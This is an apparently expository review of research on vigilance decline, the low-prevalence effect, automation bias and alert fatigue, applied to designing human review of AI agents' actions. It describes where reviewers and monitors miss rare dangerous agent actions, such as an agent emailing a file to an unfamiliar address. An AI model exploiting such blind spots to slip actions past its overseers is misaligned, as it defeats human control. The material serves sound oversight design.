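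The third experiment was designed to find out why feedback works, but feedback had no effect. Robison and colleagues noticed that the students in this experiment had scored higher on reasoning tests, and that across the first and third experiments feedback helped low scorers most. This may explain the result, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and the third experiment also took place in a different laboratory. Feedback also did not change how motivated people said they were. In some older studies even false feedback helped, as long as people believed it, so the benefit may not depend on learning one's true score.

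The first two experiments count against the simplest version of resource theory. Its defenders could reply that feedback keeps effort above some necessary level while the resource continues to deplete. Robison and colleagues discuss this possibility but have not tested it. *Advances in vigilance research*, an editorial by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), concludes that no single theory fully explains the decline, though it also cites new experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced it. Periodic scores cost little and might help, but an organisation should check whether they help its own reviewers.

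### A million women's mammograms

Researchers have looked for the decline in English breast screening, where missing a cancer has serious consequences. Two trained readers examine each woman's X-rays, usually in batches, and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If readers become less vigilant towards the end of a batch, two who read it in the same order will both be least vigilant for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a simple remedy, having the second reader work through the batch backwards.

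The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres and randomly assigned 37,688 batches of their X-rays to be read by two readers in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which just excludes the 0.05-point gain the researchers designed the trial to detect. Recalls and disagreements between readers also barely differed. The second reader could see the first reader's decision in 30 of the centres, but the result was the same in the other 16.

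The batches were short, with a median of 35 women, and 40 take only 20 to 30 minutes to read, so the trial could have missed a decline that sets in later. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, therefore reanalysed the same data, joining batches that a reader had examined without a break of at least 20 minutes. They also added cancers found within three years of screening, so that they could count misses. The analysis covered 360 experts and 1,069,566 women, and followed readers for up to 200 cases, or about two hours at the median pace.

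| Cases since last break | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.66% | 7.1 | 74 seconds |
| 20 | 4.24% | 7.0 | 64 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 6.8 | 61 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 6.4 | 55 seconds |

These are estimates from a statistical model. Readers became faster, and they made fewer errors in total because they recalled fewer healthy women. The paper reports no significant change in sensitivity in the medical sense, which is the hit rate, or the share of women with cancer whom readers recalled. Sensitivity in the signal-detection sense, d′, also held steady, while readers' criterion for recalling women became stricter.

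The number of cancers found falls by about 9% in the table. This could easily be chance, since the interval for the trend runs from a fall of about a fifth over 200 cases to a rise of about 3%. But a stricter criterion should reduce detections somewhat. If readers began by catching 80% of cancers, then under the bell-curve model a change in criterion large enough to explain the drop in false alarms would reduce this to about 74%, which is well within that interval. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, radiologists' detections fell by 5% and their false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. The English study is strong evidence against a collapse in detection during a long session, but it does not exclude a modest fall, which would be important because one missed cancer matters more than one unnecessary recall.

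Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked alternative explanations. Recalls fell during the session whether readers worked forwards or backwards, so the order of the women cannot explain the trend. The trend also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions of a given minimum length, so it does not come from mixing quick readers who work for a long time with slower ones who stop early. However, this comparison does not account for readers choosing when to stop. If they stopped whenever they felt themselves slipping, the sessions that reached 200 cases would be the ones in which they felt fine.

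Breaks had an unexpected effect. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more, and each time the rate then fell again. A break seems to have made them more suspicious for a while, and mostly produced more false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish. (The Rhode Island study does not directly contradict this, because it counted hours of the day instead of cases since a break and found its rise in recalls with a different kind of image.)

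### Why the clinic and the laboratory differ

Laboratory studies with test sets of X-rays have found declines in detection, so the peculiarities of X-ray reading cannot be the whole explanation. The 2016 paper suggests that incentives differ, since nobody is harmed when a volunteer misses a cancer in a test set. The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that the conditions researchers use to measure the vigilance decrement create it.

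The pace of the task and how long the signal stays visible are at least as likely to matter. An observer who looked away during Mackworth's brief double jump missed it, whereas a mammogram reader can look at an image for as long as they want and go back if their mind wanders. Mammogram readers also choose their own breaks, see images that vary more than a clock hand does, and have a professional reason to care. None of the field studies varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

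Results from other workplaces are mixed. A wartime report on radar operators found a decline after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and 45 minutes of searching for aircraft, though it gave few details of its methods. A later study added simulated aircraft to live radar data for 16 operators and found no decline. In a four-month study at an airport, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Detection did decline with time when the bags came quickly. European aviation rules nevertheless require screeners to take breaks every 20 to 30 minutes.

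Defenders of the laboratory finding can fairly say that the mammography results do not refute it, because Broadbent had already concluded, half a century before the English study, that performance does not decline when signals last. Klein and Feltmate think no single study can escape the trade-off between the control of laboratory tasks and the realism of field studies. The mammography results do show that a 30-minute limit does not apply to every job that involves looking for rare problems. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues expect their mammography result to carry over mainly to other medical images that experts read at their own pace.

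### Three oversight jobs

| | Mackworth's clock | Watching a live stream | Approving requests | Auditing logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace | Experimenter | Agent | Reviewer, often under pressure | Auditor |
| How long a problem stays visible | A moment | Until it scrolls away | Until the reviewer answers | As long as needed |
| Load on memory | Low | High: the task, its limits and earlier steps | Moderate | High, but the auditor can look back |
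| Closest field evidence | Wartime radar | Radar, fast baggage screening | Anthropic's testers | Mammography |

Watching a live stream of agent actions involves nearly everything that worsens the decline in detection. Events appear quickly and vanish, and the reviewer has to compare each one with a remembered set of permissions. A designer should expect detection to fall within the first half hour unless a test with planted errors shows otherwise. Shorter sessions and regular performance scores are reasonable precautions, but changing the task may achieve more. If risky actions stay on the screen until the reviewer dismisses them, or the agent pauses before taking them, the reviewer no longer has to catch a passing signal.

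Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous requests after 50 prompts, although Broadbent's rule suggests that reviewers should not get worse at spotting them, because each request waits for an answer. The expectation account fits this result better than a depleted supply of attention does, though lapses would look much the same. If the cause is a stricter criterion for refusing, a break might make reviewers more willing to refuse for a while, since breaks partly reset the criterion of mammogram readers. Reviewers would then also block more safe commands.

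Auditing logs is the closest of the three to reading mammograms, and there is no good evidence for forcing auditors to stop every 20 or 30 minutes. But mammogram readers in England must examine at least 5,000 women's X-rays a year, take an annual test, and work in centres that review the cancers they missed. They also judge each woman separately, whereas step 40 of an agent's log may make sense only in light of step 3. An organisation that wants to rely on the mammography result should give its auditors similar training, tell them what they missed, and plant errors early and late in long logs to see whether the result holds.

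## Why rare failures are missed

Long sessions are one reason that reviewers miss dangerous actions. Another is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the decline on Mackworth's clock, which depended on a fleeting signal, this effect appears even when each display stays on the screen until the observer answers. It matters for oversight because nearly everything an agent does is harmless.

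### From 7% to 30%

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search displays somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses happened because people saw the target but, after hundreds of "no" answers, pressed the "no" key before they could stop themselves. In their experiment, 20 young adults each searched 1,400 times for a tool among up to 18 objects. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

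| Displays with a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections | False alarms without corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% |

About 94% of the corrections were to misses, so people had often noticed the tool too late. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not affect errors when people can correct them. That conclusion is too strong, because misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and a study with ten people in each group could easily fail to distinguish a real rise of that size from chance.

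Later experiments in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) report that a chance to correct or confirm answers removes the effect of rarity in simple searches but not in harder ones. For agents, a short delay before an approved command runs would let a reviewer cancel a reflexive approval, but it would not help a reviewer who never recognised the danger. Warnings may not help much either. Fleck and Mitroff told all participants that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "no" automatically, yet those who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the tools.

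Many studies together give strong evidence that people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most of them between a target prevalence of 2–5% and one of about 50%. When targets were rare, observers' criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity did not clearly change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, and the team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. The true shift may therefore be smaller, but the estimate would have to be enormously exaggerated for the true shift to be negligible.

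The shift was much larger, by about 0.97, in studies that told people after every search whether they were right. In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback. When people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect, and they count more doubtful cases as targets. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overestimate the effect in the workplace.

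Reviewers of agents get lopsided feedback. A harmless command they approve usually runs without incident, which confirms their decision, while the harm from a dangerous one may stay hidden for weeks. In the laboratory, a similar stream of confirmed "no" answers makes observers stricter about answering "yes", but only a test could show whether reviewers of agents respond the same way.

### Mammograms, smears and baggage

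The best workplace evidence comes from a hospital's breast screening service. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. Each mammogram went to one radiologist. They spread the mammograms over nine months, so the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, at a prevalence of 50%.

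The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the later session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six readers found seven in the later session. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists in the later session also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but people who know they are being tested may also look harder. The reported rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, and a criterion (c) of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the session. Rarity should change the criterion in this way. Laboratory studies do not typically find such a change in sensitivity, so something else about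 the setting may have contributed.

In an earlier laboratory study, published in 2003, David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change how well radiologists separated diseased from healthy cases overall. This seemed to contradict the low-prevalence effect, but overall accuracy in separating cases does not reflect changes in the criterion. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. Chen and Howe cite experiments that found the low-prevalence effect in newly trained airport screeners and in cytologists, who examine cervical smears. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

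How often each kind of target appears matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search bags for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, and some may have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agent can fail in many ways, and each is much rarer than failure in general.

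### Two decisions in every search

In 2010, Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed the multiple-decision model to explain these misses. In this model, the observer selects an item and decides whether it is the target. If the observer decides it is not, they then decide whether to keep looking. According to the model, when targets are rare, observers need more evidence before they call something a target, and they also stop searching sooner.

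An auditor who reads a 300-step log can make either of two mistakes. They may see the agent email a file to an unfamiliar address at step 212 and decide that someone probably authorised it, or they may find nothing wrong by step 150 and sign off without reading the rest. An approval prompt that shows one short command mainly allows the first mistake.

In an experiment whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Wolfe and Van Wert tested whether hasty, habitual answers could fully explain why people miss rare targets. They put targets in 98% of the displays. False alarms rose, as expected if people had loosened their criterion for answering "yes", but people did not answer "yes" any faster, so speed could not account for the increase.

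Eye-tracking studies support both parts of the model. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) summarise these studies as showing that people often miss rare targets because they never look directly at them. When people do look at a rare target, they are more likely to reject it than if it were common. But the model does not fit every result. In one of Chen and Howe's experiments, people took about as long to answer "no" when targets were rare as when they were common.

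Dewis and colleagues offer a rival explanation. They had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether their minds had been on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for the larger part of the low-prevalence effect. This is plausible, since lapses of attention can look like a strict criterion for reporting a target, but people who had just noticed a mistake may have been more likely to say that their minds had wandered. Mind wandering also cannot explain the whole pattern, because it made people slower to answer "no", whereas rarity made them faster.

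### The criterion that the task itself calls for

A reviewer who is paying full attention may still use a strict criterion. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few errors as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally. In signal detection theory, safe and dangerous actions produce evidence that follows two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are d′ apart. A dangerous action is e^(d′x) times as likely as a safe one to produce evidence of strength x, measured from the midpoint between the curves.

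Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous. The reviewer should block an action when it is more likely to be dangerous than safe:

p × e^(d′x) > 1 − p

Taking logarithms and dividing by d′ gives the value of x at which the reviewer should start to block, which is the best criterion:

ln(β) = ln((1 − p) ÷ p)  and  c = ln(β) ÷ d′

Blocking makes sense only when the evidence is at least β times as likely under danger as under safety. The hit rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a distance back into a proportion.

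Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2. If half of all actions are dangerous, β is 1 and c is 0, so the reviewer catches Φ(1), or 84%, of the dangerous ones. If only 1% are dangerous, β is 99 and c is ln(99) ÷ 2, or about 2.3. The reviewer then catches only Φ(−1.3), or about 10%, of the dangerous actions, despite being just as able to tell them from safe ones.

This reviewer is doing what minimizing errors requires. If 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, approving everything would produce 100 errors, while the best criterion would produce about 95 (90 misses and 5 false alarms). With a criterion of 0, the reviewer would catch 84 of the dangerous actions but block about 1,570 safe ones.

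If the two errors are not equally harmful, β is multiplied by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm brings β back to 1 and the hit rate back to 84%, but nearly 19 safe actions are then blocked for every dangerous one caught. Better evidence raises the hit rate almost as much while blocking far fewer safe actions.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Dangerous actions | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Hit rate | Safe actions blocked, per 10,000 actions |
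|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 793 |
| 2 | 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 10% | 5 |
| 2 | 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 1,571 |
| 4 | 1% | 1 | 1.1 | 80% | 8 |

This arithmetic applies to any observer, human or machine, that knows the prevalence and aims to minimise total errors, because it doesn't depend on attention, boredom or brains. For the same reason, a classifier built to be right as often as possible on data with 1% dangerous actions may do best by letting most of those actions through. Experiments on actual AI monitors are needed to show whether they shift their criterion as danger becomes rarer.

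People shift their criterion in the direction the formula predicts, but do not match it exactly. For Fleck and Mitroff's participants without a correction key, the average rates give a d′ of about 3.7 for both common and rare tools, but c rose from about 0.6 for common tools to about 1.4 for rare ones. The best criterion would have risen from 0 to about 1.0. These estimates are rough because there were very few false alarms, and they treat accidental key presses as part of the criterion.

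*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012) suggests that observers may instead aim to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. With a d′ of 2 and a prevalence of 1%, that aim would produce a hit rate of about 32% instead of 10%. But that aim does not fit Fleck and Mitroff's data. In the block with the rarest tools, the average person without a correction key missed about six tools and made less than one false alarm.

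### Making people search harder

Several remedies try to make people search more thoroughly, but most have done little to narrow the gap in detection between rare and common targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed attempts, including showing searchers which areas they had not yet looked at, presenting half of the items at a time, and making searchers wait before answering. Recording people on video improved detection overall but did not narrow the gap.

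Changing the question worked better at first: the effect disappeared when people had to pick the item in every display that most resembled the target. But this method makes people pick an item even when there is no target. When another team also asked people to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target, the effect returned. An auditor who had to name the riskiest step in every log might therefore look at the right step and still dismiss it.

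### Bursts and planted cases

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one raised detection of rare targets. People searched 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage at a prevalence of 2%, with no feedback. These searches were interspersed with ten bursts of 40 in which half the bags held a weapon and people learned whether they were right. People then missed targets no more often at 2% prevalence than at 50%, but false alarms rose and sensitivity stayed about the same. The bursts also added 40% more searches, and Chen and Howe note that their effect wears off within a few dozen cases. When other studies tried bursts with airport screeners and cytologists, participants became more willing to report a target and their sensitivity also improved.

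Becker and colleagues scattered the extra cases through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which had a target. Adding 50 displays with known targets and feedback raised detection in the original 250. Scattering the added displays worked about as well as showing them in a burst. False alarms did not rise, but they were so rare that a looser criterion would have been hard to detect.

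The third experiment used eye tracking to look for the cause. With planted cases, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, because the planted cases drew their eyes towards items that resembled the planted targets. People looked at about as many items as before, and were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

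In the second experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, people got better at finding Ts but not at finding Os. A reviewer who sees only planted file deletions may likewise get no better at noticing a leaked password. Planted cases therefore need to cover every kind of failure the reviewer is meant to catch, which is difficult for failures nobody has thought of.

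Chen and Howe compared planting targets with adding a second reader, keeping the total workload the same. Real targets appeared in 4% of images. In one arrangement, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, with planted targets raising the apparent prevalence to 44%, and reviewers then checked the images that person had flagged.

With easily recognised letters, planted cases increased hits and may have improved sensitivity slightly. With blurred discs that resembled tumours, hits probably increased, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Only 13 or 14 people did the initial reading in each experiment, so the estimates are imprecise. The difference in results is plausible, though, because a looser criterion adds more false alarms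 when safe cases look like dangerous ones. Planted cases are therefore more promising for helping reviewers catch commands that plainly delete a database than code with a subtle flaw.

### Second readers and changed rewards

If two reviewers each missed 30% of dangerous actions independently, both would miss only 9%. But reviewers who have learned that danger is rare may not miss actions independently. In Wolfe's 2007 experiments, pairs missed as many rare targets as the better member would have missed alone, though Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which a second reader did reduce the effect. A designer who adds a second reviewer should count how often both miss the same planted case, because multiplying their separate miss rates assumes independence.

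The formula implies that rewards should affect detection, because they change how much a miss matters relative to a false alarm. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. When reward and prevalence had opposing effects, the effect of prevalence was stronger. Merely telling reviewers that misses matter more may therefore have only a small effect, especially if they still lose time whenever they block a command.

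False feedback has a larger effect, but it is hard to justify because reviewers who discovered the deception would have good reason to ignore honest feedback afterwards. In the 2012 study, people who were told that some of their correct "no" answers had been misses detected more targets. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram task in which exaggerated reports of misses shifted participants' decision criterion so far that the usual effect reversed.

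An automatic filter can also make dangerous actions less rare in the reviewer's queue. Suppose it passes on 1,000 of 10,000 actions, including 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. Dangerous actions then make up 9% of the queue, up from 1%. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who minimises total errors would catch about 39 dangerous actions and block 14 safe ones, compared with 10 and 5 without the filter. This assumes that the reviewer can tell dangerous actions from safe ones as well in the filtered queue as in the full set, which may be optimistic because the filter removes the safe actions that are easiest to recognise. The reviewer also never sees the ten dangerous actions that the filter fails to pass on.

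## Deference to machines, ignored alerts and lost skills

Reviewers who work with an automatic filter or an AI monitor may rely on it too much, a tendency that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls automation bias. A related term, complacency, means checking an automated system too little. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of automation bias error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow the system's advice although other information contradicts it. Experiments since the 1990s leave little doubt that people make both errors. Reported rates range from a few per cent to nearly two thirds, partly because researchers count the errors differently.

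### The cockpit experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine was meant to detect malfunctions but missed some. The routine's reliability either stayed constant or alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the missed malfunctions. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed these malfunctions efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. The result therefore applies most directly to someone who does other work while an agent runs, and less to a dedicated reviewer.

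*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a larger experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. They steered, followed their position on a map and watched a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them when an event needed a response. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong prompt for another six. Participants knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

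| Events | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 18% | 6% |
| 6 with no prompt | 3% | 41% |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | No prompt to follow | 65% |

(The 3% and the 18% are not comparable, because any response to an unprompted event, even the wrong one, counted as noticing it.)

Overall, people with the aid still did better, responding correctly to 89% of events compared with 84%. At the rates in the table, the aid would stop helping only if it handled fewer than about 80% of events correctly, assuming people kept following it as readily. But this calculation gives every event the same weight, so an aid that prevented ten trivial slips and caused one disaster would count as a success.

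Overconfidence in the aid does not explain the errors. The aid gave prompts for 94% of events, but participants estimated that it did so for only about 81%. Those who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid relieved them of responsibility, although they answered this question after the flights and may have been trying to explain their own mistakes.

Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. They then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, so an auditor relying on the questionnaire would have missed the problem.

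In a second experiment, Skitka tested three remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with every prompt made a difference. Training had a partial effect. Students who learned that they could check the aid's prompts followed 64% of the wrong ones, those who learned that they must check them followed 55%, and those who also learned about automation bias followed 43%. None of the training reduced omission errors. This result gives some support to the assumption behind Article 14 that awareness helps, but only for commission errors and only shortly after training. In their 2010 review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts and teams as well as novices.

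### Language models as advisers

Recent experiments with AI advice find the same effect. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91% in the group with unaltered advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

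The flawed recommendations probably had a larger effect than this gap suggests, because the average appears to include the three cases with sound advice. If the doctors did equally well on those, they were right on only about 62% of the others. The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the flawed recommendations made doctors do worse than they would have alone.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Those 38 cases give the 7% automation bias rate that the paper reports. The rate did not change under time pressure, but the experts' errors became larger.

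The 7% cannot be compared with the 65% in the cockpit experiment because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, whereas the 65% is a share of wrong prompts only. If the AI had been wrong in a quarter of the assessments, the experts would have adopted its mistake in 27% of those cases. A designer who quotes a rate of automation bias needs to say what it is a share of.

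People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with West Point cadets. The rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among cadets, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A reviewer of AI agents could similarly reject correct advice by overruling a monitor that rightly flagged a command. Tests of reviewers should therefore include both correct and incorrect warnings.

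There is less evidence from the field. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Researchers checked whether doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, and a classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the assessments from the notes of those who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that doctors would catch a wrong assessment.

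Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both habits are usually reasonable, but they would produce automation bias when the plan or the tests are wrong. Reviewers may also be less willing to admit doubt after seeing an AI's advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy. Reviewers who have already seen the AI's verdict might therefore rarely use an "unsure, send to a colleague" button.

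The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reasonably concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The effect has appeared in students, pilots and doctors, and with both simple alarms and language models, which is strong evidence that it is real. But this evidence comes from separate experiments rather than one study repeated across many labs, and no single rate can be applied to people who approve an agent's commands.

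### Deciding before the AI answers

Part of the problem may be that people see the AI's answer first. Anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by a suggestion seen first, is one of the best-replicated effects in psychology. The first Many Labs project, published in 2014, tested 13 psychological effects in 36 groups of participants, and anchoring was among the strongest. People who first saw a high number gave higher estimates of quantities such as the height of Mount Everest than people who first saw a low one.

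These were guesses about quantities that most people do not know, but a reviewer who approves a command is not estimating a number. The finding applies best to tasks such as scoring an action's risk after seeing the monitor's score. The obvious remedy is for reviewers to record their own score before they see the monitor's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this remedy among others. They call it a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick judgements and makes people think when they decide. In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made people decide before they saw the suggestion, wait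 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

| Correct ingredient picked | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The middle row is calculated from the other two. When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also seems to have slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right, though a gap of that size could be chance. At these rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. For an agent that is rarely wrong, forcing is therefore justified only if missing a danger is much worse than blocking a good action.

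The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a delay. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they saw the recommendation only after deciding for themselves. Deciding first does not protect people completely, since the pathologists made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones.

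The loss in user satisfaction was smaller than the paper's abstract implies. According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64 for suggestions shown at once). Ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but not significantly so, and people found the task no harder. A clearer pattern was that individuals who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its review interface by asking users which they preferred might therefore choose one that lets more errors through.

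Buçinca and colleagues also found that, on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. At finding the right ingredient to replace, which is closer to spotting a fault, people who enjoy effortful thinking and those who don't improved by a similar amount.

An interface could show reviewers an agent's command first, then the agent's explanation, and then the monitor's verdict, so that they can judge the command before seeing the other two. Anchoring is well established, but the evidence that this order helps is moderate at best, because it comes from short tasks with online workers and a few related studies.

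### Why attention costs more as errors become rarer

Even an unbiased, rested reviewer may have little reason to check an AI that is almost always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI improves.

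The reasoning is short. Let p be the chance that the AI makes an error and q the chance that a reviewer who makes an effort catches it. A reviewer who makes no effort accepts everything. If the employer pays a bonus B for each final output that is right, effort raises the reviewer's expected bonus by B × p × q. Effort costs the reviewer c, so it is worthwhile only if

B × p × q ≥ c, or B ≥ c ÷ (p × q)

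Suppose a reviewer gets a bonus for each correct output, and checking an output takes time and effort worth 10 cents to them and catches 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the bonus must be at least $1.25 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1% it must be at least $12.50, and at 0.1% at least $125. The employer pays the bonus for nearly every output, because nearly every output is right even without review. In principle, the employer could recover the money by lowering basic pay, but one missed error would then cost the reviewer $125.

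The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of the research describes three ways a rational organisation might respond: adopting advanced AI more slowly, dropping human review and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The last option fits poorly with the 1993 flight experiment, in which people became complacent when reliability stayed constant and did better when it varied. More practically, the summary also suggests using AI with predictable weak spots, so that people know where to look.

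Planted errors are another solution, because the employer decides how common they are. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, a bonus of $2.50 for each one caught is enough in the example above. The bonus costs the employer about 10 cents per output, however good the AI becomes. Reviewers must be unable to tell planted errors from real ones, or they will make an effort only for the planted ones.

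This result assumes that people respond only to money, which is too simple for most professionals. It is also purely mathematical and doesn't measure how much attention falls. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses on people working with an AI. The bonuses targeted cases where human judgement should help most, and they improved the joint performance of the people and the AI. They also increased mental load, reduced the number of people who finished the task, and sometimes made people rely less on the AI when it was clearly better.

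### Why clinicians ignore alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that interrupts people to ask for a decision. Studies have found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts about prescriptions, and the usual explanation is "alert fatigue". Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, pointed out that the term covers two ideas. One is overload, in which clinicians have too much to process and cannot pick out the alerts that matter. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

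They tested both ideas with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care between 2010 and mid-2013.

| Possible cause | What happened to acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| More patients or more visits per year | No clear change |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
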